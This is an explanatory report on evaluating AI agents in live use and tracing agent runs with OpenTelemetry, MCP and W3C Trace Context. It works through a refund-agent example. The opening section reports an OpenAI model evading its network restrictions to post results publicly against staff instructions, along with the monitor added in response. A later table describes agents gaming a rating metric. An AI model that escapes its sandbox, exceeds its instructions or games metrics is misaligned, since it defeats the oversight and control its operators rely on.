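OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company gave a limited group of its own staff access to a new model that could work unsupervised for very long periods. Through monitoring, OpenAI found unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not covered, such as attempts to act outside the model's restricted environment. Earlier models usually stopped when they met such a limit and returned to the user, but the new one often kept trying.

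In one example, during an internal evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The benchmark's instructions were for entrants to submit results on the public site GitHub, and the model got past its network restrictions and did so. As in the AISI exercise, the test reached the outside world. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

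OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new evaluations from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of steps that each look acceptable can lead to a forbidden result. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion in the following weeks.

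The account is good evidence that live use can reveal behaviour that a company's tests have missed. It is weaker evidence of how well the new safeguards work, because OpenAI designed them in response to these incidents and then tested them on similar ones. It also omits the number of incidents and the date of the first, so it is unclear how long the monitoring took to reveal the problem. The users were OpenAI's own staff, who are better placed than most to notice and report strange behaviour.

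### What is known about frequency

The cases show that an AI product can pass its tests and then do badly in use, even at companies that spend heavily on testing. They don't show how often this happens, because that requires also counting the releases that passed their tests and then worked well. OpenAI mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, which is too few to estimate a rate. The published cases also aren't a fair sample, because companies are more likely to explain a failure that thousands of people have complained about, and they can't report one that nobody has noticed.

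Surveys cover more companies, but they report how teams evaluate their agents, not whether test results matched results in use. The most careful is *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 responses to an online survey. Of the teams interviewed, 14 had agents in full production and 6 had pilots with real users. The main results are based on the 86 survey responses that concerned agents in production or pilot use. The study ran from April to November 2025.

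One study reports that 74% of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. The figure comes from a question that only 31 people answered, and they could choose more than one method. Of the 31, 23 (74%) used human checking, 52% used an automated judge and 42% used fixed rules. The answers don't show which method they relied on most. Even if the 31 had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%.

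Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 (75%) had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams therefore had no benchmark scores to compare with results in use, and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live use. Some said that building a benchmark was too expensive or that each client's version of the agent differed too much. Others could not easily tell when a run had gone wrong. The team behind an insurance agent, for example, learned of errors only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

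The survey also suggests that companies manage this uncertainty by limiting what agents do on their own. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes no more than about ten steps before a person intervenes. Some of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it, or require an expert to approve each action. These experts may catch mistakes that testing missed, so part of the gap between test results and results in use may never appear as failures.

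Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through professional contacts and advertised the survey on social media and at events connected with the University of California, Berkeley. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers also sought out successful deployments, so the study offers little evidence about agents that companies abandoned. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of prevalence. The leading models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, are now several generations old.

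LangChain, which sells software for building and observing agents, found in its own survey that 89% of respondents had some form of observability for their agents, 52% ran offline evaluations and 37% ran online ones. The company benefits from interest in these tools, and people who answer a vendor's survey may be more likely than others to use them. In the survey, 48% of respondents did not run offline evaluations, while 75% of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a team can test offline without a curated benchmark, but the difference is a reason not to rely on either number. The finding that recording runs is more common than scoring them is more believable, since scoring takes more work.

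### A test made from companies' own work

*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) is a benchmark of 94 tasks drawn from the work that seven companies give their agents. It keeps features that benchmark authors usually remove, such as vague instructions, unstated requirements and information scattered over several documents. The researchers worked with experts at the companies to decide what counted as a good result, and scored the tasks with a mix of fixed checks, written marking schemes and automated judges.

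One study tested six models in four commercial agent products, in 14 combinations. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. Scores also varied by field, from 62.0 in technology research to 30.0 in human resources.

The 11-point difference between products is the most useful result for a company with an agent. A model that scores well in one harness may not do so in another, which fits the Claude Code complaints, where quality fell although the model was the same. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each of its own models before release, however, so the difference could be smaller between two harnesses that neither favour nor handicap the model.

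AlphaEval is an offline test. Its tasks come from real businesses, but no customer responds to the agent and no order database changes as it works. Lu and colleagues interpret the low scores as a gap between research and production, but they directly measured only how hard the tasks were for the models of early 2026. To measure the gap, they would have to compare the scores with the same agents' performance at the seven companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the score of 64.41 no longer indicates what the best agents can do.

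Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies that make AI products. Seventeen had little confidence that they could tell whether a new model improved their product, and seven had no explicit criteria for evaluation. At 19, developers did the testing as a side task. The sample is small, but a company in any of these positions would struggle to notice a gap between its tests and live use.

### Kinds of failure in live use

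*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) proposes seven kinds of failure that standard scores tend to miss. Several are forms of drift, in which behaviour changes gradually while the usual metrics still look good. The shop examples in the table are invented, but the times are the ones Pandey reports for the systems the categories are based on.

| Failure | How it might look at the shop | Time to detection |
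|---|---|---|
| An early error that later steps build on | The agent picks the kettle, then correctly confirms that the kettle qualifies for a refund | Several days |
| A tool that returns old or partial data without an error | The lookup times out and supplies yesterday's list of orders | Not given |
| A narrowing range of outputs | The agent offers nearly everyone the same voucher | 1–2 weeks |
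| Different decisions through different channels | The same complaint succeeds by chat and fails by email | Not given |
| A correct decision with a wrong explanation | The agent rightly refuses a refund but records the wrong reason | Not given |
| Loss of quality under heavy load | At busy times, the software skips the customer's order history to save time | Not given |
| Success on a measurable goal at the expense of the real one | The shop rewards high ratings, and the agent refunds too freely | Several weeks |

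The evidence behind the list is weak. Pandey, an independent researcher, draws on systems that handle about a billion events a day but does not name them or publish data from them. Some examples involve recommendation or risk-scoring systems, which are not agents in the sense used here.

Pandey also proposes a set of metrics and reports that they detect all seven failures, but the four experiments use artificial data made to contain the failure being tested. In one, the simulated system's outputs fall into 20 categories at first, then 8, then 3, while Pandey holds its accuracy almost constant. The proposed diversity score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs. With 100 outputs in each period, the score drops from 0.20 to 0.08 to 0.03. This confirms that the score registers a change Pandey built into the data, but it doesn't show how often such changes occur in real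 agents or how many false alarms the score would raise.

The better-documented cases give some support to individual categories. The GPT-4o update resembles the last category, since training on users' ratings appears to have moved the model away from what OpenAI wanted. The wrong refund belongs to the first, and Pandey describes a similar case in which a system confused two nearly identical client records and every later step passed its own check. The categories are useful as a list of things to test for, but Pandey gives little basis for deciding which deserve the most attention.

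### Results that teams cannot act on

A team that finds a decline doesn't always know how to correct it. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who develop products with language models. Of these, 17 described some form of this problem: they had collected evaluation data but couldn't turn it into specific improvements. One participant asked the developers what to do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether answers rest on the documents supplied, and got no answer. Another said that when evaluators report problems late in development, the team tends to release the product anyway and never fix the problems.

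The researchers recorded and transcribed the interviews, which took place between February and May 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Two people developed the scheme for sorting the answers. The interviews are good evidence that the problem exists and of how practitioners experience it. The participants came through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the 17 out of 19 doesn't give an estimate for the industry. Their products included chatbots, summarisers and search tools, and few were clearly agents. Agents have more steps and tools, so tracing a bad result to its cause is probably harder with them, but the study didn't test this.

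Many participants relied on "vibe checks", in which a developer tries the product and forms an impression. van der Maden and colleagues argue that such checks are a necessary response to unpredictable models, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of replacing them. The GPT-4o case gives this view some support, since the testers' impression was a better guide than the metrics. But nobody has published how often testers feel that something is off with a model that then does well. OpenAI's testers also couldn't say clearly what was wrong, which made their warning easy to overrule.

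van der Maden and colleagues identify two causes of the gap. One is that feedback can be valid without pointing to a remedy. A tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising, but the team couldn't tell whether to change its tone, its persona or the length of its replies. The other is that a product has many interacting parts, including the prompt, the model, its settings and the search that supplies it with documents, and a low score doesn't identify the one at fault. A record of each step can help with this second problem, as it could with the wrong refund.

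## How an agent's run is recorded as a trace

Each program that takes part in an agent's run sends separate spans. The spans carry enough identifiers for a storage system to assemble them into a trace, which is structured as a tree.

### From a step to a stored span

Instrumentation is the code that creates spans. Just before the harness calls the refund tool, the instrumentation opens a span with a name and a start time. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing API* specification recommends names that describe a class of operations. For example, `get_account` is a good name, but `get_account/42` is too specific because the account number belongs in an attribute.

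The new span's place in the tree depends on the context, an object in which each program keeps track of its active span. If the context holds a span, that span becomes the parent. The new span copies the parent's trace identifier and gets its own span identifier. If the context holds no span, the new span becomes the root of a new trace, with a new trace identifier. This rule causes most of the broken traces described below.

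While the step runs, the instrumentation can add attributes to the span, such as the model's name, and events, which are timestamped notes. When the step finishes, the instrumentation closes the span with an end time, after which the span's attributes and status can't be changed. If the customer complains the next day, the shop has to store her complaint elsewhere, with the identifiers of the span it concerns.

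OpenTelemetry's *Traces* defines three values for a span's status. Unset, the default, means the operation finished without an error. Error means something failed, and Ok means a developer explicitly marked the operation as successful. In the trace of the wrong refund, every span would normally end as Unset. Setting Ok whenever the payment service returned a success code would make the mistake harder to find, because under the standard, Ok is final and analysis tools should suppress any errors they would otherwise report for that span.

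An exporter sends finished spans to a server, usually in batches. It uses the OpenTelemetry Protocol (OTLP), in which the client, here the exporter, sends an export request and the server replies. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.11.0* defines how to carry these messages over HTTP or gRPC, a system for calls between programs. The default port for gRPC is 4317. The server can accept all the spans, or reject some and report how many it rejected. The client may retry after a temporary failure, waiting longer each time, but must discard the data after a permanent one.

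The server at the other end is often the Collector, a separate program that receives telemetry and passes it on. OpenTelemetry's *Architecture* describes it as a pipeline in which receivers take in data, processors change or drop it, and exporters send it out. A processor could delete the customer's address from every span, or drop most traces under a sampling rule. Each exporter gets its own copy, so the shop can send the same trace to a troubleshooting system and to an evaluation tool. A company can run a Collector beside each application or share one among many. OpenTelemetry calls the first arrangement an "agent", which has nothing to do with language models.

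Spans can be lost at several points along this route. OTLP confirms delivery only between one sender and the next receiver, so the harness may get a confirmation for a span that the Collector then fails to forward. Many gRPC servers reject messages larger than 4 MiB, and a batch of spans containing long prompts could exceed that limit. A missing span is therefore weak evidence that a step didn't happen.

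### The refund run as a span tree

The agent's run on the broken lamp took 6.2 seconds and produced six spans:

```
refund agent                   0.0–6.2 s   6.2 s
├── model call 1               0.1–1.5 s   1.4 s   1,200 tokens in, 60 out
├── tool call: look up orders  1.5–1.8 s   0.3 s
├── model call 2               1.8–3.7 s   1.9 s   1,500 tokens in, 70 out
├── tool call: refund          3.7–4.3 s   0.6 s
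└── model call 3               4.3–6.1 s   1.8 s   1,700 tokens in, 90 out
```

Providers measure and price text in tokens, which are pieces of words. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a tree of the same shape for the coding assistant Copilot, using the standard names `invoke_agent`, `chat` and `execute_tool` for the three kinds of span.

The harness makes every call itself, so all five spans have the agent span as their parent. This includes the refund, even though the request for it came from the second model call. The tree shows only that the refund followed that call, so an engineer has to infer from the order, or from the recorded text, that the call led to the refund.

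The model calls took 1.4 + 1.9 + 1.8 = 5.1 seconds and the tool calls took 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 seconds. The remaining 0.2 of the 6.2 seconds was harness overhead, such as preparing the first request and delivering the final answer. Based on the start and end times, half of this overhead came before the first model call and half after the last, but no child span records what the harness was doing then. Model calls account for 82% of the total, so a faster order database would barely shorten the customer's wait.

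The token counts give the cost. At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the calculation is:

- input: 4,400 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0132
- output: 220 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.0033
- total: $0.0165

At 200,000 runs a day, the shop would pay $3,300. Input makes up 80% of the cost because each model call resends the conversation so far. The estimate would be too high if the provider charged less for text it had stored from an earlier call. It could be too low because spans for failed or aborted requests may have no token counts.

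So far, this run looks the same as a correct one. The wrong order number appears in the arguments of the refund tool call, which instrumentation can store as an attribute on that tool's span. Instrumentation for AI models usually omits this attribute by default because it may contain sensitive data, so the shop has to turn on content capture to record it.

Even then, the attribute shows only that the agent refunded the kettle. The customer's message, which reveals the mistake, is in the input to the model calls. The shop could also add the order number to the refund span as its own attribute, without recording the conversation. In a similar example from OpenTelemetry, a span for adding an item to a shopping cart carries the IDs of the user, item and cart.

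### Carrying a trace from one program to another

The refund tool calls a payment service, which is a separate program with its own context. To join the payment to the same tree, the harness has to send its trace and span identifiers along with the request. This is context propagation. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), from the consortium that sets standards for the web, defines the usual format, an HTTP header called `traceparent`. W3C gives this example:

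`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The header has four fields, written in hexadecimal (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f) and separated by hyphens.

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | `00` | The format of the header | 2 digits; `ff` is invalid |
| trace-id | `4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736` | The whole trace | 32 digits; all zeros is invalid |
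| parent-id | `00f067aa0ba902b7` | The caller's current span | 16 digits; all zeros is invalid |
| trace-flags | `01` | Options; `01` means the caller may have recorded this request | 2 digits, for eight yes-or-no flags; the 2021 version defines only one |

Suppose these identifiers belong to the shop's refund span. The payment service reads the header, opens a span with the same trace-id and records `00f067aa0ba902b7` as its parent. If it then calls a bank, it sends the same trace-id but puts its own span's identifier in the parent-id field. The storage system can rebuild the whole tree even though each span records only its immediate parent.

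If the trace-id or parent-id is invalid, the receiver must ignore the header, so its spans start a new trace. The recording flag is only a recommendation. A receiver may disregard it because it is too busy, or because an untrustworthy caller could set the flag on every request to overload it. Two optional headers are sent the same way. `tracestate` holds data for particular tracing vendors, and `baggage` holds other named values that later programs might need.

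### How a trace breaks in two

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets a harness call tools that other programs run. If the shop puts its refund tool behind an MCP server and the harness doesn't pass on the context, the server finds no active span and starts a new trace.

| Span | Without propagation | With propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Refund tool call, in the harness | Trace A, under the agent span | Trace A, under the agent span |
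| Refund request, in the MCP server | Trace B, no parent | Trace A, under the refund tool call |
| Payment, in the payment service | Trace B, under the MCP server's span | Trace A, under the MCP server's span |

Without propagation, the agent's trace ends at the tool call, and the payment is recorded in a separate trace without the customer or her complaint. The shop starts 200,000 runs a day, or more than two a second on average, so an engineer can't reliably match the two traces by time alone. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about similarly scattered logs.

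An HTTP header can't always carry the trace context to an MCP server, because a harness can also talk to a server on the same machine through standard input and output, which have no headers. MCP therefore puts the context in the message itself, in a metadata field called `_meta`, which works over either connection, as the vendor OpenObserve notes. Several tools already did this before the protocol documented it. The release notes for the protocol's 28 July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) specify the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. A trace can now run from the user's application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls, and appear as one tree.

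The exact names matter because names in this field conventionally take a prefix based on a domain name. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal behind the change exempted these names because some developers might otherwise write `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which programs looking for the plain name would miss. The header and the message field can also differ. Anthropic's Claude Code sends `traceparent` as a header on HTTP requests to MCP servers, and a server that checked only `_meta` would not find a context sent that way.

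A program in the middle can preserve a trace without recording anything itself. The developer Kludex (2026) added tracing to MCP's Python toolkit, with spans for both client and server. The toolkit records these spans only if the user sets up OpenTelemetry's recording software. Under OpenTelemetry's rules, a program without that software can still pass on the context it received. The trace would then lack the MCP server's own step but remain connected, and the payment would appear directly under the refund tool call.

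The same break can occur when one agent hands work to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at IBM in which an orchestrating agent passes requests to specialised ones. Five of the agents record their model and tool calls with OpenTelemetry, but each writes to its own log, so an engineer following one request has to join the logs of every agent it reached. Siddharth and colleagues note that passing the trace context through Agent2Agent, the protocol the agents use to communicate, would let engineers follow the request directly. Even in a system built to help engineers work with telemetry, instrumenting each agent well did not produce a single trace of the whole request.

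A shop has less control over an outside company. A payment provider, for example, may distrust identifiers from its customers and start its own trace. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* allows for this and suggests that the new trace link to the old one.

### Ways to instrument an agent

The shop can get its spans from the agent framework, from a library that patches the model provider's client, from a gateway, or from code its own developers write.

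| Method | What it records well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Native support in the framework | The agent loop, including model calls, tool calls and sub-agents | Work inside other programs, and anything the framework's makers left out |
| Library that patches a provider's client | The timing, model and token counts of each model call | Tools and harness steps that don't use that client |
| Gateway | Every request that passes through it, from any program | Work inside the harness, and which requests belong to one run if the agent sends no context |
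| Hand-written spans | Facts specific to the business, such as the order number | Every step that the developers didn't think to cover |

The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, has native support for tracing. It runs Claude Code as a separate process, and that process creates all the telemetry, according to Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry*. If the shop built its refund agent with the SDK, the 6.2-second span would be a `claude_code.interaction`, the three model calls would be `claude_code.llm_request` spans and the two tool calls would be `claude_code.tool` spans. Each tool span has two children, one for the wait for permission and one for the execution.

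If the shop's chat service has an active span when it starts the agent, the toolkit also gives the new process a `traceparent` value through an environment variable (a setting that a program receives at launch), so the agent's run appears inside the chat service's trace. Claude Code passes the same kind of value to the commands it runs, which lets them place their spans in the trace. However, Anthropic deliberately doesn't pass on Claude Code's export settings, so those commands need their own to send their spans anywhere.

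The shop would have to turn on telemetry, which is off by default. Tracing is in beta, so span names may change between releases. The standard identity attributes describe the account that calls Anthropic, which would be the shop's own on every run, so the shop has to attach a customer's identifier to each request to find that customer's refund later. Claude Code exports traces every five seconds by default, and if the server kills the process first, the spans still waiting are lost. When an execution fails, Claude Code marks the execution span as an error but always leaves the parent tool span as Unset, so a search for errors among tool spans would find none.

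Many software libraries have no built-in OpenTelemetry support. An instrumentation library can add it from outside, for example by wrapping the function that sends a request to the model so that every call opens and closes a span. This records the model calls without changes to the application's own code. The main weakness is that the wrapper may depend on details that the other library's developers never promised to keep. Strands Agents, an agent framework, patches private parts of MCP's Python package to join the server's spans to the client's trace. It patches only version 1 of the package because those parts are not stable in later versions. Version 2 passes on the trace context by itself.

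An organisation can route its agents' requests through a program called a gateway. DZone's *End-to-End Tracing and Observability*, a tutorial by Daniel Oh from October 2026, places one between an agent and its tools. To answer one question about a customer, the agent lists its tools, checks the customer's status and then fetches the logs for that customer's region. Without tracing, the access logs show these steps as isolated requests. In Oh's design, the gateway creates a span for each request, including its checks on what the agent may do, and passes `traceparent` to the tool server.

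A gateway between the agent and the model can match a request to its response, but it can't link three requests to the same run unless the agent sends a shared identifier. The model's request for the refund and the tool's result both pass through the gateway as text. If the gateway recorded that text, it would capture the kettle's order number, but it couldn't measure how long the refund took or confirm that the harness carried it out as requested.

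**Hand-written spans.** Only the shop's developers know that the order number matters, so some hand-written attributes are worth having in any setup. Writing all the spans by hand is riskier, because developers must remember to close every span, even when a step fails, and to update the code whenever the agent changes. With several agents, they also need rules about which agent records what. Honeycomb, an observability vendor, recommends that the calling agent create the span for a handoff and that every agent have its own name. A span without a name appears as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's timeline.

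For most organisations, native support with a few hand-written attributes is probably the best start. A gateway makes more sense for an organisation with many teams, since it covers agents whose developers added no instrumentation. Combining methods can produce duplicate spans. If the framework and a patched client both record the same three model calls, summing over all the spans gives 8,800 input tokens instead of 4,400 and doubles the estimated cost.

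### Runs that don't fit neatly into a tree

The refund fits a tree well because it takes six seconds and the agent does one thing at a time. In OpenTelemetry, a span can have only one parent, and an exporter normally sends a span only after it has ended. Both rules work less well for longer and more complicated runs.

If an agent works for three days, its root span reaches storage only on the third day, or never if the process crashes, although many of its finished child spans will already be there. The trace could also become too large to read. The vendor Datadog warns that traces of busy systems can grow to thousands of spans, many of them irrelevant to the problem being investigated. To limit trace size, Claude Code normally starts a new trace for each user message. It puts a session identifier on every span so that an engineer can search for the whole session. But if a single message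 starts three days of work, the developers have to divide the work themselves, perhaps into one trace per subtask.

Span links can connect those traces. A link refers from one span to another, in the same trace or a different one, and records a causal relationship without making either span the other's parent. Coralogix, another vendor, describes using links for background jobs, where one trace covers the request that queued the job and another covers the job itself, which may run hours later.

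Parallel sub-agents can be recorded in a tree, each on its own branch under the tool call that started it. But subtracting each sub-agent's duration from the parent's no longer gives the overhead, because the durations overlap. If two sub-agents run side by side for 2 and 3 seconds, their parent may last only 3 seconds, and subtracting both would give an overhead of −2 seconds. The correct overhead is the parent's duration minus the time during which at least one sub-agent was running.

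The tree is less suitable when the sub-agents' results are combined, because the combining step depends on all of them. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* recommends giving that step's span links to each sub-agent's span and no parent. This is hard to reconcile with its *Tracing API*, under which a span without a parent starts a new trace. The conflict is easy to avoid for an agent, because the model call that combines the results happens during the main agent's run. Its span can therefore have the main agent's span as its parent and links to the sub-agents' spans.

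Retries can appear as events within one span or as separate spans. When Claude Code resends a failed request to the model, it records each attempt as an event in the same span. If the refund agent's 1.9-second call had included a failed attempt, an engineer who looked only at the duration would wrongly conclude that the model was slow. When the model decides to call a tool again, the harness opens a new span beside the old one. Two refund spans could mean that the first attempt failed, or that the payment went through but the confirmation never arrived, in which case the shop may have paid the customer twice. The trace alone may not show which happened.

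An agent's span includes the time spent waiting for human approval. If a manager takes 40 minutes to approve a refund, the span lasts more than 40 minutes, and a few such runs will distort the average response time unless the shop measures the wait separately, as Claude Code does. The harness may also shut down during the wait. When a developer's script postpones a tool call, Claude Code saves the trace context, and after the session resumes it attaches the tool's spans to the earlier trace. OpenTelemetry permits this because a span can be a parent even after it has ended. But anyone who reads or scores the trace during the wait will see a run with no refund.

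A customer who writes back the next day starts a new run with a new trace. A conversation identifier can connect it to the earlier run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines this as a unique identifier for a conversation, session or thread, and instrumentation should add it when it is available. If the shop puts the same identifier on both runs, an engineer can start from the complaint and find the original refund. The identifier only groups the runs, whereas a link can show that one particular step led to another.

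Memory carried between runs is the hardest case, because the connection may cross conversations. Suppose that after the first refund, the agent records in a note that this customer's broken item was the kettle. Three months later, in a new conversation, it reads the note and refuses a refund on the kettle. The second trace shows the agent reading the note, but not where the note came from. The shop could store the original trace and span identifiers with every note, and add a link to that span whenever the agent reads the note. The engineer could then follow the link back to the first mistake, if the shop still had the old trace. The link would not prove that the note caused the refusal, since the agent may have decided on other grounds.

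## The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

A tree of spans shows the order of an agent's steps. Adding up tokens or counting tool calls across many agents also requires every library to describe those steps in the same way. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions are its agreed names and meanings for telemetry. They let developers working separately instrument different libraries in different languages and still produce data with the same structure (OpenTelemetry, 2026). The conventions for generative AI cover model calls, agents, tools and MCP, and most of their names begin with `gen_ai.`. They are already useful, but they are still changing and many libraries follow them only in part.

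### Names, types and silent zeros

A convention specifies an attribute's name, its type, how strongly OpenTelemetry wants it included (the requirement level) and how likely it is to change (the stability). For example, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` records the number of tokens in a model's input as an integer. Its requirement level is Recommended and its stability is Development, which means OpenTelemetry may still rename or redefine the attribute.

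The conventions assign each attribute one of four requirement levels. Instrumentation must always record Required attributes, and must record Conditionally Required ones when a stated condition holds. For example, it must record the error type if a call fails. It should normally record Recommended attributes, and it records Opt-In attributes, which include the text of prompts and answers, only if the user asks for them. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* makes only two attributes of a model call Required, the operation name and the provider name. Token counts are Recommended, so a span can omit them and still meet every strict requirement.

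Suppose the shop's cost dashboard adds up `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` over a day's spans, but its library still uses the older name, `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens`. The query finds nothing to add, so the dashboard shows zero. It gives no error because some spans, such as those for tool calls, normally lack token counts. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), a talk by an engineer at the observability vendor Datadog, lists these silent failures among the main reasons to care about the conventions.

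A partial undercount is harder to notice than a total of zero. If half of the shop's 200,000 daily runs go through the outdated library, the dashboard will show 440 million input tokens instead of 880 million, and the shop may think it has halved its costs.

Trace viewers depend on names too. OpenSearch's *Instrument Agent with OpenTelemetry* describes a viewer that sorts spans by the attribute `gen_ai.operation.name`. The viewer recognises one value each for agents, model calls and tool calls, and puts everything else in a general category called "FRAMEWORK", so even some standard operations, such as a document search, end up there.

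### The main operations

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the registry of attributes, lists nine standard operations. Five of them matter most for agents.

| Operation | What the span covers | Most useful attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `chat` | One call to a model | Requested and responding model, token counts, reason the model stopped |
| `invoke_agent` | One call to an agent | Agent's name and version, conversation identifier |
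| `invoke_workflow` | A predefined sequence of steps | Workflow's name |
| `execute_tool` | One tool call | Tool's name, call identifier; arguments and result if the user opts in |
| `retrieval` | A search for documents | Data source; query and documents found, with relevance scores |

If one of the standard names applies, instrumentation must use it. Otherwise, it may use a custom name. An agent span's kind is `INTERNAL` if the agent runs inside the calling program, as the shop's does, and `CLIENT` if it runs on a remote service.

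With a made-up model name, three of the refund run's six spans might look like this:

| Span name | Attribute | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent refund-agent` | `gen_ai.agent.version` | `2026-12-01` |
| | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `conv_81` |
| `chat example-model` (second call) | `gen_ai.request.model` | `example-model` |
| | `gen_ai.response.model` | `example-model-2026-11-03` |
| | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1500 |
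| | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 70 |
| | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `["tool_calls"]` |
| `execute_tool refund` | `gen_ai.tool.name` | `refund` |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `call_2` |
| | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (Opt-In) | the kettle's order number |

The call identifier links the refund to the model call that requested it, which the span tree does not do. In the standard message format, a model's request for a tool carries an identifier, and the tool's span can carry the same one. An engineer who finds `call_2` in both places knows which model call chose the kettle. The model's request is in the recorded messages, so its identifier is available only with content capture.

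The agent's version is Conditionally Required, which means it must be recorded when it is available. If the shop changes the version every time it edits the prompt, an engineer can tell which runs used the old prompt. The conventions have no attribute for an order number, so the shop has to add its own.

### Which model answered

The requested model is the name in the agent's code, and the responding model is the exact one that produced the answer. They can differ because a general name often points to a dated version, and the provider may change which version that is. Comparing the two attributes would have revealed that Google had replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash, if the responses included the new model's name.

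The provider name recorded on a span can be wrong, because many companies offer their models through copies of OpenAI's interface, and a library written for that interface may record `openai` for all of them. OpenTelemetry therefore asks only that instrumentation set the name using the information available to it, and suggests checking the model names and server address to identify the actual system. The provider name also indicates which company-specific attributes to expect. For example, a span marked `aws.bedrock` should not carry attributes that begin with `openai.`.

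### Counting tokens

Providers often charge less for input tokens that they have cached from an earlier call. Suppose that 1,500 of the 1,700 input tokens in the refund run's third model call are cached. Under the conventions, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` includes cached tokens, so it should be 1,700, and `gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens` should be 1,500.

Some providers report the different kinds of input separately, so the library has to add them up. A library that copies only the uncached figure will record 200 tokens, and a dashboard that adds the two standard attributes together will show 3,200. Both mistakes produce plausible numbers. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) advises developers to convert token counts to a common basis before sending them to a cost dashboard.

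The cost calculation needs both numbers. At $3 per million input tokens, and a tenth of that for cached ones, the third call's input costs:

- uncached: 200 × $3 / 1,000,000 = $0.0006
- cached: 1,500 × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $0.00045
- total: $0.00105

Charging all 1,700 tokens at the full price would give $0.0051, nearly five times as much.

Output tokens can also be counted twice. Some models generate reasoning before they answer, and `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens` records the number of tokens used for it. The output total already includes these tokens, so adding them again would overstate the cost.

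### Two metrics for every model call

The two main client metrics are `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, in seconds, and `gen_ai.client.token.usage`. Both are histograms, which count the values that fall into each of several ranges. They can cover every call even if the shop keeps only a few traces. For answers that arrive piece by piece, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* adds metrics for the time to the first piece and the time per later piece.

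The recommended histogram ranges for token counts are wide. Each boundary is four times the last, from 1 to about 67 million, according to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, by the database vendor Greptime. The refund run's inputs of 1,200, 1,500 and 1,700 tokens all fall in the range between 1,024 and 4,096. If a longer prompt raised all three to 4,000, the count in each range would stay the same, but an average calculated from the histogram's running total would rise.

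Greptime also notes that when a provider reports both used and billable tokens, instrumentation should report the billable number. If it can't obtain a count efficiently, it should omit the count instead of estimating it. The metric's only predefined token types are input and output, so calculating the cost of cached input accurately requires data from the spans.

### Recording a verdict

A separate event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, records the outcome of an evaluation. It can hold the name of the measure, a score, a label and an explanation. The label is needed because a score of 1 may mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another.

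If a reviewer at the shop spotted the wrong refund the next morning, the event could have the name `CorrectOrder`, the score 0, the label `fail` and an explanation that the customer had complained about the lamp. The event can arrive after the model call's span has closed and refer to the response it concerns. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, published by the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) stresses that OpenTelemetry only carries the result and doesn't evaluate the run.

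### Tools behind MCP

The MCP conventions cover both the program that calls a tool and the separate program that provides it. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* defines attributes for the method, such as `tools/call`, and for the protocol version. The tool's name goes in the general attribute `gen_ai.tool.name`. OpenObserve warns developers against `mcp.tool.name`, which looks right but isn't in the conventions.

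According to OpenTelemetry's *McpIncubatingMetrics*, the client times a request from sending it to receiving the response, and the server times it from receiving the request to sending the result. If the harness records 0.6 seconds for the refund and the server records 0.4, the other 0.2 seconds was spent on the connection or on waiting. Two other metrics measure the length of whole sessions.

An agent framework and an MCP library could both create a span for the same tool call. Under the conventions, the MCP library should prevent this by looking for an existing tool span and adding its own attributes to that span instead of creating another.

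### From private vocabularies to a shared one

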